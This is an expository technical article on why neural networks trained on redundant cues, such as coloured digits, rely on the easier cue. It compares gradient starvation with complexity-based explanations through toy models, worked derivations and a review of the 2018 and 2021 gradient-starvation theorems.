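# Cue choice in neural networks: learning speed and gradient starvation versus complexity

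## Competing cues and the two explanations of which one a network uses

A neural network learns to classify images from labelled examples. During training, a program gives the network an image, compares its output with the correct label, and slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error on that image. After many thousands of adjustments, the network labels most of the examples correctly. It can do this using any property of the images that predicts the label, and such a property is called a *cue*.

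Suppose a network is trained to label handwritten digits "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9), and every low digit in the training images is red and every high digit is green. Colour and shape are then *redundant cues*, meaning that either one alone predicts every label, so the training data don't determine which one the network should use. Networks in this position usually learn the colour rule (red means low, green means high), and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the network learns colour sooner, and this weakens the training signal that would have taught it shape. The other is that the colour rule is less complex, and networks favour less complex rules whatever the course of training.

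Redundant cues are common outside the laboratory, and they tend to stop agreeing later. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

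### Testing which cue a network relies on

The usual test of a classifier cannot show which cue it uses. Engineers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the network on it afterwards. In the digit example, the images they set aside follow the same colour scheme as the training images, so the colour rule and the shape rule get the same score. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape.

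A test in which the cues disagree separates the rules. For a red 7, the colour rule gives "low" and the shape rule gives "high". The *dominant cue* is the one that the trained network's answers follow over many such images. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses the term cue reversal for this kind of test.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple figures in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all varied together, so that each cue predicted the label equally well. They then tested the networks on every combination of cues and scored the same answers against each cue's labelling in turn. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and one third for every other cue. Colour scored near 100% in all three network designs, over ten runs from different random starting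 weights. In two of the designs the other cues scored one third. The remaining design, a convolutional network (which scans an image with small filters), still made some use of scale, shape and orientation. When the experimenters left colour out, scale became dominant.

The pattern in those 2021 networks has held up in later work. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew ten kinds of digit with ten kinds of texture. They trained a simple classifier on top of image encoders whose weights stayed fixed, most of them already trained on other images. When texture matched the digit in every training image, the classifier scored 0.987 on new matched images and 0.005 on conflicting ones, where random guessing would have scored 0.1. It followed the texture on 97.5% of the conflicting images. When texture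 matched the digit only as often as chance during training, conflict accuracy was 0.589. Because the encoders were fixed, these results show how easily a classifier can exploit a cue the encoders already represent, but not how a network develops from scratch. Park and colleagues therefore also trained whole networks on small photographs with a texture laid over them. With a perfectly matched texture, conflict accuracy was 0.000.

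A conflict score is a fair test only if the cues predict the label equally well in training, and in one popular version of the coloured digits they do not. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) used training images in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other, while random errors in the labels held the shape rule to 75%. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on a test set with the colours mostly reversed. But colour was the better evidence in training, so a statistically ideal classifier would have relied on it too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by separating a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract it from the input. The paper measures a network's reliance on a cue, subtracts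 the reliance of the optimal classifier for the same data, and counts only the remainder as bias.

The other difficulty is that a ratio doesn't show how much the network has learned. A common benchmark pastes the texture of one object onto the shape of another and reports what share of the correct answers matched the shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. This matters here because a network that answers "low" to a red 7 may never have learned shapes, or may have learned them and given colour more weight. Separate tests can distinguish these two cases. Pezeshki and colleagues tested on grey digits, digits with reversed colour, blank grey images and blank images that kept only the colour. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026),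 in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use one test set per cue, in which only that cue correlates with the label, and also measure how far accuracy drops when they shuffle a single cue across the images.

### Simplicity bias as the thing to be explained

Using colour over shape is one instance of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to use simple rules. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks used a cue with a linear relation to the label instead of one with a nonlinear relation, even when the nonlinear cue predicted the label better.

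The term "simplicity bias" is easily mistaken for an explanation. To say that a network used colour "because of simplicity bias" is only to say that it did what networks usually do. The statement is also circular if the only reason for calling colour simple is that networks keep using it. Some of the confusion comes from the literature, which uses the phrase in two ways. Pezeshki and colleagues treat simplicity bias as one of several names for the phenomenon they set out to explain, alongside implicit regularization and spectral bias. Scimeca and colleagues use the phrase for a proposed cause, the abundance of simple functions among all the functions a network's weights can express. It is safer to use the phrase only for the observation.

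Simplicity biases also appear outside large image classifiers. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports them in both 207 people and small two-layer networks. Both learned to sort drawings of bugs, six of which followed a rule about a single feature and two of which were exceptions. A bias found in such different learners could have more than one cause.

### Why confident examples stop contributing

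The first explanation rests on a property of the quantity that training reduces. For a two-way classification the network outputs a single number $z$ for each image, the *logit*. A positive logit means "high", a negative one "low", and its size expresses confidence. Write the correct label as $y=+1$ for high and $y=-1$ for low. The product $m=yz$ is then positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident in that right answer. The probability that the network assigns to the correct label is

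$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

and the *cross-entropy loss* on the image is $-\log p$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$. (With more than two labels there is one logit per label, and the behaviour is the same.)

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the loss's *gradient*, its rate of change with respect to that weight. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logit gives $-y(1-p)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight $w$ is therefore

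$$-y\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. It multiplies the gradient of every weight, whatever that weight responds to.

| $m$ | Probability of correct label | Loss | Factor $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
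| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

For a red 3 in the training set, the logit starts near zero and the factor at 0.5. If the network learns colour first, and redness alone brings the logit to −4, the factor falls to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its starting value. The weights that would have come to respond to the curves of the 3 then get adjustments that are smaller by the same proportion, even though those weights did nothing to reduce the loss. Geirhos and colleagues had already made the general point, listing cross-entropy among the reasons networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

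The signal fades on every image only if colour and shape always agree. If one low digit in ten were green, the colour rule would get those images wrong. An image with $m=-2$ has a factor of 0.881, larger than at the start of training, and shape, unlike colour, can lower the loss on it without raising the loss on the others. Even when the two cues always agree, the signal never reaches exactly zero, so the arithmetic shows that shape is learned more slowly but not whether it is eventually learned.

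### The two explanations and where they part

In *gradient starvation*, a cue that already accounts for the labels weakens the training signal for another cue. On this explanation, the network relies on colour because it learned colour first. That removed most of the loss and left too little gradient for the network to learn shape equally well.

According to the *complexity account*, colour dominates because "red means low" is a simpler rule than any rule about the shapes of ten digits. How rules rank by complexity does not depend on the course of training. In Scimeca and colleagues' version, far more weight settings implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple one.

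Both accounts predict that colour wins in the ordinary digit experiment, so repeating that result cannot decide between them. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses both and cites a finding that gradient-free training methods also favour simple solutions. Gradient starvation cannot explain that finding, because it requires gradients. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly cites work that finds a simplicity bias in networks with random weights, before any training. These findings show that starvation is not the only possible source of simplicity bias, but they leave open what decides between colour and shape in networks trained by gradient descent, as nearly all are.

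A better test would slow colour down without changing its rule, but learning speed can be measured in two ways. Speed in *steps* is the number of weight updates a network needs before it uses a cue, with the set of training images held fixed. The starvation explanation concerns this speed, since it depends on which cue reduces the loss first during a single training run. Speed in *examples* is the number of different labelled images a network needs before it can use the cue, when training at each dataset size runs to the end. Marty and colleagues measure this speed. Their digits carry a small watermark from a bank of random patterns, in addition to colour and shape, and a larger bank makes the watermark slower in this sense because the network has to memorise more patterns. A cue can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. With a very faint tint, a few dozen images might be enough to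 determine the rule, but the weights would still need many steps to grow until the tint changed the logit much.

Neither explanation concerns *running time*, the time a trained network takes to produce an answer. An ordinary image classifier performs the same arithmetic whether it uses colour or shape. Faster hardware reduces the hours that training takes but not the number of training steps.

An experimenter could make the red and green so pale that the network takes more steps to learn colour than shape, while keeping every low digit reddish and every high digit greenish. If gradient starvation determines which cue the network uses, it should switch to shape and classify a pale red 7 as "high", because learning shape first removes most of the loss and weakens the gradient for colour. On this explanation, slowing colour learning only slightly, so that colour is still learned first, should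 have little effect or lead the network to use a mixture of the two cues. If a fixed complexity ranking determines the cue, the network should still classify the pale red 7 as "low", though after more training, because the rule "reddish means low" is as simple as before.

This experiment has to slow the learning of colour without making colour less reliable. If a tenth of the digits were recoloured at random, for instance, even an ideal classifier would put more weight on shape, so a switch from colour to shape would not show that learning speed decided the choice. Hermann and colleagues raise this objection to the 2021 theory of starvation, because its measure of a cue's "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. In their own images, a circle and a square each have a colour that predicts the label, and the experimenters change the size of one object while keeping its predictivity the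 same.

The contrast between the two explanations also depends on measuring complexity independently of learning. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from how many examples a network needs to learn it. On that measure, a change that increased the number of examples needed to learn the colour rule would also make that rule more complex, so a switch to shape would fit both explanations.

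## How a quickly learned cue slows the learning of others

A classifier with two inputs can show gradient starvation and is small enough to solve by hand. One input is a number for colour and the other is a number for shape. A high digit has colour +3 and shape +1, and a low digit has colour −3 and shape −1. The sign of either number gives the label on every training image, so the cues are redundant and their rules are equally short. The cues differ only in magnitude, with the larger representing a vivid colour and the smaller a faint outline.

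### A linear model

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With weight $w_1$ on colour and $w_2$ on shape, the margin is the same on every training image:

$$m = 3w_1 + w_2.$$

Both weights start at zero, so the model starts at $p=0.5$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 3(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 1-p,$$

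where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Colour contributes $3w_1$ to the margin, and this contribution grows at the rate $9(1-p)$. The input size counts twice, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and then also multiplies that weight. Shape's contribution grows at the rate $1-p$. The factor $1-p$ is common to both and cancels from the ratio, so the contributions stand at 9 to 1 throughout training.

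Suppose training stops when the model is 99% confident. The margin is then $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$, of which colour supplies 4.14 and shape 0.46. If the colour input is set to zero, leaving only the shape, the model gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.46})$, or about 61%. With only the colour, the probability is 98%.

Only part of that gap is due to starvation. Shape has the smaller input, so a model would learn it slowly even with no competing cue. Training a model on shape alone separates the two effects. Its margin satisfies $m + e^m - 1 = t$, so it is 90% confident at $t \approx 10.3$, when the two-cue model reaches 99%. The small input therefore accounts for the drop from 99% to 90%, and the presence of colour for the drop from 90% to 61%.

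### Weights that grow in proportion to their size

In a network with a hidden layer, an input reaches the output through at least two weights, and the network multiplies them together. A small change to the linear model reproduces this. Replace each weight with the square of a parameter, so that $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$, and train the parameters. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) analyses models of this kind, which are equivalent to networks where each input has its own hidden unit. The model still computes a weighted sum, but it learns differently. By the chain rule, $du_1/dt = 6u_1(1-p)$ and $du_2/dt = 2u_2(1-p)$, which gives

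$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 12\,w_1(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 4\,w_2(1-p).$$

Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, as a bank balance does under compound interest, and colour's interest rate is three times shape's. If both weights start at $w_0$, then at every moment

$$\frac{w_2}{w_0} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_0}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If both parameters start at one millionth, both weights start at $10^{-12}$. To make the model 99% confident, the colour weight has to reach about 1.53, which takes roughly 40 doublings. In that time the shape weight doubles between 13 and 14 times and reaches only $1.15\times10^{-8}$. Using shape alone, the model is 50.0000003% confident, which is practically chance.

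Under proportional growth, each stretch of training multiplies the colour weight by more than the shape weight while both are small, so the ratio between them keeps growing. In the linear model, extra training adds to both contributions and leaves the ratio at 9 to 1. With smaller initial weights, the colour weight doubles more times before it is large enough to affect the loss, so the ratio is larger by then.

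The shape-only comparison gives a different result in this model:

| | Linear model | Squared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time $t$ for the two-cue model to reach 99% | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Its confidence on shape alone at that time | 61% | 50% |
| Confidence of a shape-only model at the same time | 90% | 50% |
| Time for the shape-only model to reach 99% | 103 | 21.5 |
| Two-cue model's confidence on shape alone at that later time | 67% | 50% |

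When the two-cue model with squared parameters reaches 99%, starvation has not yet made any visible difference. The shape-only model is also at 50%, because its weight grows slowly and is still about one millionth. It later learns its cue completely, by $t\approx21.5$. By then, colour in the two-cue model has cut the factor $1-p$ to less than a thousandth, which leaves so little gradient that the shape weight has hardly moved.

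In the two-cue example, the faster cue dominates more when the parameters start smaller. The model in *Kernel and Rich Regimes* has two parameters per input, with $w=u^2-v^2$, so a weight can start at zero however large the parameters are. If every parameter starts at 1, the cues' contributions end at 9.6 to 1, with 61% confidence on shape alone, almost the same as in the linear model. If they start at 0.1, the ratio is 88 to 1 and the confidence 51%. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) prove in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that the starting size and the training loss at which training stops jointly determine which behaviour appears. In their simulations, moderate values of both gave solutions unlike either extreme. An ordinary network may therefore lie somewhere between 9 to 1 and winner-takes-all, but we cannot work out where from the two-cue model.

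### Squared error and deeper networks

Starvation also occurs with squared error, the squared difference between the network's output and a target value. Every weight's gradient contains that difference, called the *residual*, in place of the $1-p$ in the cross-entropy gradient. When the linear two-cue model is trained on squared error with targets of +1 and −1, the two cues' contributions again grow in a 9 to 1 ratio until they add up to 1. The residual is then zero and learning stops permanently, with colour supplying 0.9 and shape 0.1, whereas some gradient always remains under cross-entropy.

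Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the growth law for squared error in linear networks with a hidden layer. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength $s$. From a small, balanced start, the network's version of a mode, $u$, follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u),$$

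where $\tau$ is a constant set by the step size. The factor $u$ is the proportional growth of the squared-parameter model. The time to learn a mode is about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$ from a starting value of $\epsilon$, so a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compare this with a network that has a single layer of weights. There every mode approaches its final value on the same timescale, and a strong mode has no head start in relative terms. The staggered learning therefore comes from multiplying weights together.

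Both papers derive these solutions by assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Each mode then has its own residual, $s-u$, and learning one mode does not reduce the residual of another. Redundant cues violate the first assumption, since colour and shape always vary together. The exact solutions therefore explain why a stronger cue is learned first, but they do not account for gradient starvation. In the 2013 paper, simulated networks with a nonlinear activation function followed similar curves on the same task, although the paper warns that this probably depends on the problem.

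More recent theory allows correlated inputs in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights to the output. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies squared error in the limit of very small starting weights. Its "distance-speed argument" gives the time a weight needs to become significant as a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the strength of the input's correlation with the target, and the distance depends on the random starting values along that input's chain. The weight with the shortest time grows first, and it then fits the data so quickly, compared with the long wait before, that all other weights stay near zero in the meantime. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) similarly describes an early "search phase" in which the loss stays flat while training picks out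 the weights that will grow and suppresses the rest.

By this argument, colour grows three times as fast as shape in the two-cue example. If both have the same distance to cover, colour grows first and fits every label, so shape is not learned at all. But in a three-layer network, the starting values can give colour more than three times as far to go as shape, and shape then grows first. Which cue is learned first therefore depends partly on the random starting values, even when one input is clearly stronger.

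### The 2018 theorem

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero when their input is negative. It trains on two classes with cross-entropy. They assume that two examples from the same class point in broadly the same direction (a positive inner product) and that two from different classes do not. They also assume that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class. Under these assumptions, each class trains its own units, so they can analyze one class at a time.

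These assumptions are strong, as the paper acknowledges, but they lead to a familiar equation. If class 1 consists of one repeated example $x$ and the unit's two weights start in balance, the logit $u$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2\|x\|\,u}{1+e^{u}}.$$

This is the squared-parameter model again, with growth proportional to $u$ and the same fading factor, $1/(1+e^u)=1-p$. A longer input vector speeds learning up.

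For starvation the paper varies how often a cue occurs. Every example of class 1 contains a cue $x_1$, but only a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a second cue $x_2$. Class 2 contains neither, so $x_2$ is a certain sign of class 1 wherever it appears. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be a hidden unit's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $z$ the weight from that unit to the output. For cues of length one,

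$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)z}{1+e^{z\alpha}}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}}.$$

The network learns the common cue from every example but the rare cue only from examples that contain both. Starvation appears in the second equation, where a large $\alpha$ in the denominator slows the growth of $\beta$.

The theorem follows in three steps. While $z$ and $\beta$ are positive, examples with only $x_1$ have the lower confidence and therefore the larger factor, so $\alpha$ grows at least $1/\lambda$ times as fast as $\beta$. If $\alpha$ also starts at least $1/\lambda$ times as large, it stays so. Training then stops once the network gives every class 1 example a probability of at least $1-\delta$, which happens when $z\alpha = \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. At that moment $z\beta$ is at most $\lambda$ times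 this value, and the network's confidence on an input that contains only the rare cue is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

If a cue appears in 10% of the examples and the network is trained to 99% confidence, the bound is 61%. This matches the linear example because the weaker cue's share of the logit is one tenth in both. Training to 99.99% confidence raises the bound to 72%, but to only 52% for a cue in 1% of the examples.

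The condition on the starting weights already favours the common cue, which the paper concedes is partly unfair. Its appendix proves a version that drops the condition and adds a term that depends on the starting weights. If both weights start at 0.1, and $z=\alpha$ at the stopping point as the paper assumes for its plot, the 72% becomes about 77%, so the result still holds.

The theorem establishes a delay but not a permanent loss, because the bound rises to 100% as $\delta$ shrinks towards zero. The delay can be enormous. For the bound to allow 99% confidence on the cue that occurs in 10% of examples, the network would have to be within about $10^{-20}$ of certainty on the others. The theorem also doesn't prove that the network ever reaches 100%, because the bound is only an upper limit.

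The theorem also does not cover the redundant cues of the coloured digits. Colour and shape are both present in every example, so $\lambda=1$ and the bound becomes $1-\delta$, which is no restriction. A difference in frequency therefore cannot explain why one cue dominates. The two-cue model and the 2021 theorem in *Gradient Starvation* do cover two cues that differ in strength.

### Brightened dogs

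Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on a public set of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog photographs. They rescaled the pixel values, which normally run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so that every cat image lay between 0 and 127 and every dog image between 128 and 255. They trained an image classifier similar to VGG16, a standard design from 2014, on these images without regularisation. It scored 100% on the altered training and test images but 43.2% on the original test photographs, which is worse than guessing if the test set has as many cats as dogs.

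This is good evidence that the network relied on brightness. The paper also concludes that "the most frequent feature starved all the others", because brightness was in every image while features such as whiskers were in fewer. The experiment cannot support that inference, because brightness also differed from the animals' shapes in strength and simplicity. It changed every pixel, so it was a very strong input, like the 3 in the two-cue model. It was also very simple, since a threshold on a single pixel separates the two classes. The researchers varied none of these three properties. They could have varied frequency by brightening only some of the dogs, or strength by brightening all of them by ten levels instead of more than a hundred.

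Unlike the training images, the original photographs mix dark and light pixels, so the 43.2% result doesn't show that the network learned nothing about cats and dogs. Testing it on photographs adjusted to the same brightness range would have shown whether it had learned anything about shape. The paper also doesn't report the gradients, so gradient starvation is inferred from the final accuracy.

### Measuring the fading gradient

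In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) measured gradients in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input was a list of five whole numbers, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. In 90% of the training lists, the label also matched whether the largest number was odd or even, which gave the network an easier cue. They compared the gradient from these lists with the gradient from the 10% where the easy cue was wrong. By the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times larger in one-layer networks with one attention head. In two-layer networks with two heads, it was about 17 times larger on average, though this varied widely between runs.

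They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the network is already confident on the lists that fit the easy cue. For the one-layer networks, the logistic arithmetic supports only partial saturation. A classifier that uses only a cue that is right 90% of the time reaches its lowest loss at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ on the lists that fit. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.1 on those lists and 0.9 on the exceptions, a ratio of 9, and Chou and Hoang measured 8.8. For a cue that is right 70% of the time, the calculated ratio is 2.3 and the measured ratio was 2.4. With the 90% cue, the signal from the majority falls only to about a fifth of its starting value of 0.5, because the exceptions keep the network from becoming more confident.

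Those exceptions can also teach the network the true rule. When the easy cue was right 90% of the time, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads at some point correctly classified all 2,048 lists in a test set where the easy cue was always wrong. When the cue was right only half the time, and so carried no information, none of the 30 did. One-layer networks mostly kept relying on the easy cue. Chou and Hoang suggest that the majority's fading gradient helps the larger networks by leaving the exceptions to drive the learning, but they describe their gradient evidence as correlational. The brightened photographs included no exceptions, so nothing in the training data could have led the network to stop relying on brightness in this way.

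## The 2021 gradient-starvation theorem and what it proves

The 2018 theorem is about how often a cue occurs, while Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) proved one about a cue's strength. In a simplified network, making one feature of the data stronger reduces the network's use of a weaker one. They motivate the theorem with the common explanation that the feature learned fastest starves the others. But the theorem compares networks at the end of training, so it doesn't show that learning speed causes the effect.

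### Two crescents of points

*Gradient Starvation* opens by training a network with 500 hidden units, using cross-entropy loss, to separate two classes of points in a plane. The classes form interlocking crescents ("two moons"). At first, no straight line separates them, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network then learns an almost straight boundary that ignores vertical position and runs very close to the points.

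They tried the standard remedies on the shifted data, including training for longer, penalising large weights (*weight decay*), switching off random units during training (dropout) and rescaling the activations (batch normalisation). They also replaced gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant, and changed the network's architecture and the coordinate system. None of these led to a curved boundary. Each boundary they plot is an average over ten runs, each with new points and new starting weights.

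The shift removed the points that horizontal position alone would misclassify. Like the exceptions in Chou and Hoang's lists of numbers, those points had kept the gradient large because the easy cue gave the wrong answer for them. The result fits gradient starvation, but it fits the complexity account just as well, because after the shift a straight line fits all the data and is a simpler rule than a curve. Squeezing the horizontal axis would distinguish the two accounts better, because it would weaken horizontal position as a signal while a straight line still separated the classes.

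### Treating the network as a linear model

To prove anything about this behaviour, the researchers replaced the network with a linear approximation. Let $\theta_k$ be the change in weight $k$ since the start of training. If all these changes are small, the margin on training example $i$ is approximately

$$m_i = \sum_k J_{ik}\,\theta_k,$$

where $J_{ik}$ is the rate at which that margin grows with weight $k$ at the start of training. (The approximation leaves out the network's initial output, which is a constant.) The model is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the image.

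The justification comes from very wide networks, where each weight has to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. The *neural tangent kernel* indicates how much a training step on one image $x'$ moves the logit on another image $x$. It is the sum over all weights of the logit's rate of change on $x$ times its rate of change on $x'$. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel and notes that it is unwieldy because it sums over every weight, changes during training, and depends on the random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, however, the weights barely move and the kernel keeps its initial value. Theorists call this the *lazy regime*.

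### Features, strengths and responses

The table of numbers $J$ has one row per training example and one column per weight. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, writes it as $J = USV^{\mathsf T}$, which splits it into separate patterns. Each pattern $j$ has three parts:

- a direction in the space of weights, which the paper calls a *feature*;
- a positive number $s_j$, the feature's *strength*;
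- a list of numbers $U_{ij}$, the weight of the feature in each example $i$.

Moving the weights one unit along feature $j$ changes the margin on example $i$ by $s_jU_{ij}$. A strong feature is therefore one where a small change in the weights moves the margins a long way. The network's *response* to the feature is

$$z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\,m_i,$$

and the margins follow from the responses through $m_i=\sum_j U_{ij}z_j$. If $U_{ij}$ is positive in every example, the feature agrees with the label everywhere.

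Strength sets how fast the network learns a feature. Without weight decay, gradient descent changes the response at the rate

$$\frac{dz_j}{dt} = s_j^2\sum_i U_{ij}(1-p_i),$$

where $1-p_i$ is the fading factor for example $i$. The strength enters as a square, for the same reason that a threefold difference in input size gave a ninefold difference in the two-cue model.

Strength depends on how much a direction varies across the images and in how many of them it appears, not on the labels. Changing an example's label flips the sign of one row of $J$, which changes signs in $U$ but leaves every $s_j$ unchanged. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes the theory as giving large strengths to features that align closely with the labels, but this does not follow from the definition. Hermann and colleagues' complaint that strength mixes predictivity with availability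 therefore holds only in the narrower sense that a cue present in more images covers more of the labels and is also stronger.

### The loss and its dual variables

The network minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Written in terms of responses, the penalty at the optimum is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j z_j^2/s_j^2$. A given response therefore costs less when the feature is stronger.

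Gradient descent on this loss is hard to solve directly because every margin depends on every feature. The researchers use a trick from the 1990s that introduces one new variable $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, for each example. For any such $\alpha$,

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) \;\ge\; H(\alpha)-\alpha m, \qquad H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

and the two sides are equal when $\alpha = 1/(1+e^m)$. That value is $1-p$, the fading factor from the gradient formula. The right-hand side is linear in the margin, so one can find the best weights for any given $\alpha$ exactly. They are a sum of the rows of $J$, with each row multiplied by $\alpha_i/\lambda$. The remaining task is to choose the $\alpha_i$, and climbing the resulting function step by step gives the *dual* equation of motion

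$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\,US^2U^{\mathsf T}\right),$$

in which $\eta$ is a step size and the logarithm applies to each $\alpha_i$ separately. The last term pushes the $\alpha_i$ down as the network fits the examples, and the logarithm keeps them from reaching zero. When the two terms balance, the response to feature $j$ is

$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\,\alpha_i^*.$$

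The matrix $US^2U^{\mathsf T}$ couples the examples. If each feature appeared in only one example, the matrix would be diagonal, and each response would depend only on its own feature's strength.

### Definition 2 and Theorem 2

Definition 2 of the paper states that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if raising the strength of $i$ lowers the response to $j$ at the optimum:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

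Theorem 2 gives a case where this happens. It assumes a network in the linear regime, two classes, cross-entropy with weight decay, and two features in two examples with

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta\\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix},$$

where rows are examples and columns are features. The number $\delta$ is small and positive. Example 1 depends almost entirely on feature 1, and example 2 almost entirely on feature 2, but feature 1 also helps a little with example 2. If feature 1 is the stronger of the two, the theorem states that it starves feature 2.

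The proof works to first order in $\delta$, and it also replaces $\log(1-\alpha)$ with $-\alpha$, which is accurate when the network is confident. The sign of the result does not need that second step. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $m_1$ be the values of $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and the margin on example 1 when $\delta=0$. For small $\delta$, the response to feature 2 is its uncoupled value minus

$$\delta\,C\,\bigl[a_2(1-a_2)\,m_1 + a_1\bigr],$$

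where $C$ is a positive number that does not depend on $s_1$. The term with $m_1$ is the starvation. Feature 1 raises the network's confidence on example 2, which reduces the signal that example 2 provides for learning feature 2. The term $a_1$ has a different origin. Feature 2 slightly lowers the margin on example 1, so example 1 pulls against it, and this pull weakens as the network becomes more confident on example 1.

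Strengthening feature 1 therefore has two opposite effects. If it raises $m_1$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the bracket changes by $[a_2(1-a_2)-a_1(1-a_1)]\Delta$. When feature 1 is stronger, the network is more confident on example 1, so $a_1<a_2<\tfrac12$. The change is then positive, and the response to feature 2 falls, as in the theorem.

Both conditions are necessary. If feature 1 were the weaker one, strengthening it would raise the response to feature 2. The same would happen if $\delta$ were negative, because feature 1 would then lower the margin on example 2 and the network would have to rely more on feature 2. Starvation therefore requires feature 1 to be stronger than feature 2 and also to raise the margin on example 2.

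The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The researchers illustrated it with a stronger coupling, replacing $\delta$ with 0.6 and $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ with 0.8. They kept $s_2$ at 2 and raised $s_1$ from 2 to 6. Solving the equations for $\lambda=1$, and extending them to a much larger $s_1$, gives these responses:

| Strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
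|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.155 |
| 60 | 9.37 | 0.010 |

Tripling the strength of feature 1 reduces feature 2's response by about a quarter. Near-complete starvation requires a thirtyfold difference in strength. The researchers state that the reasoning extends to more features and more classes, but they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

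### The optimum does not depend on the order of learning

With weight decay, the linearised loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which gradient descent with small enough steps reaches from any starting point. The proof depends on this fact. The dual equation does not describe how the weights move during training. The researchers' plots show the dual equation and gradient descent taking different paths to the same endpoint, which they note does not depend on the step size $\eta$.

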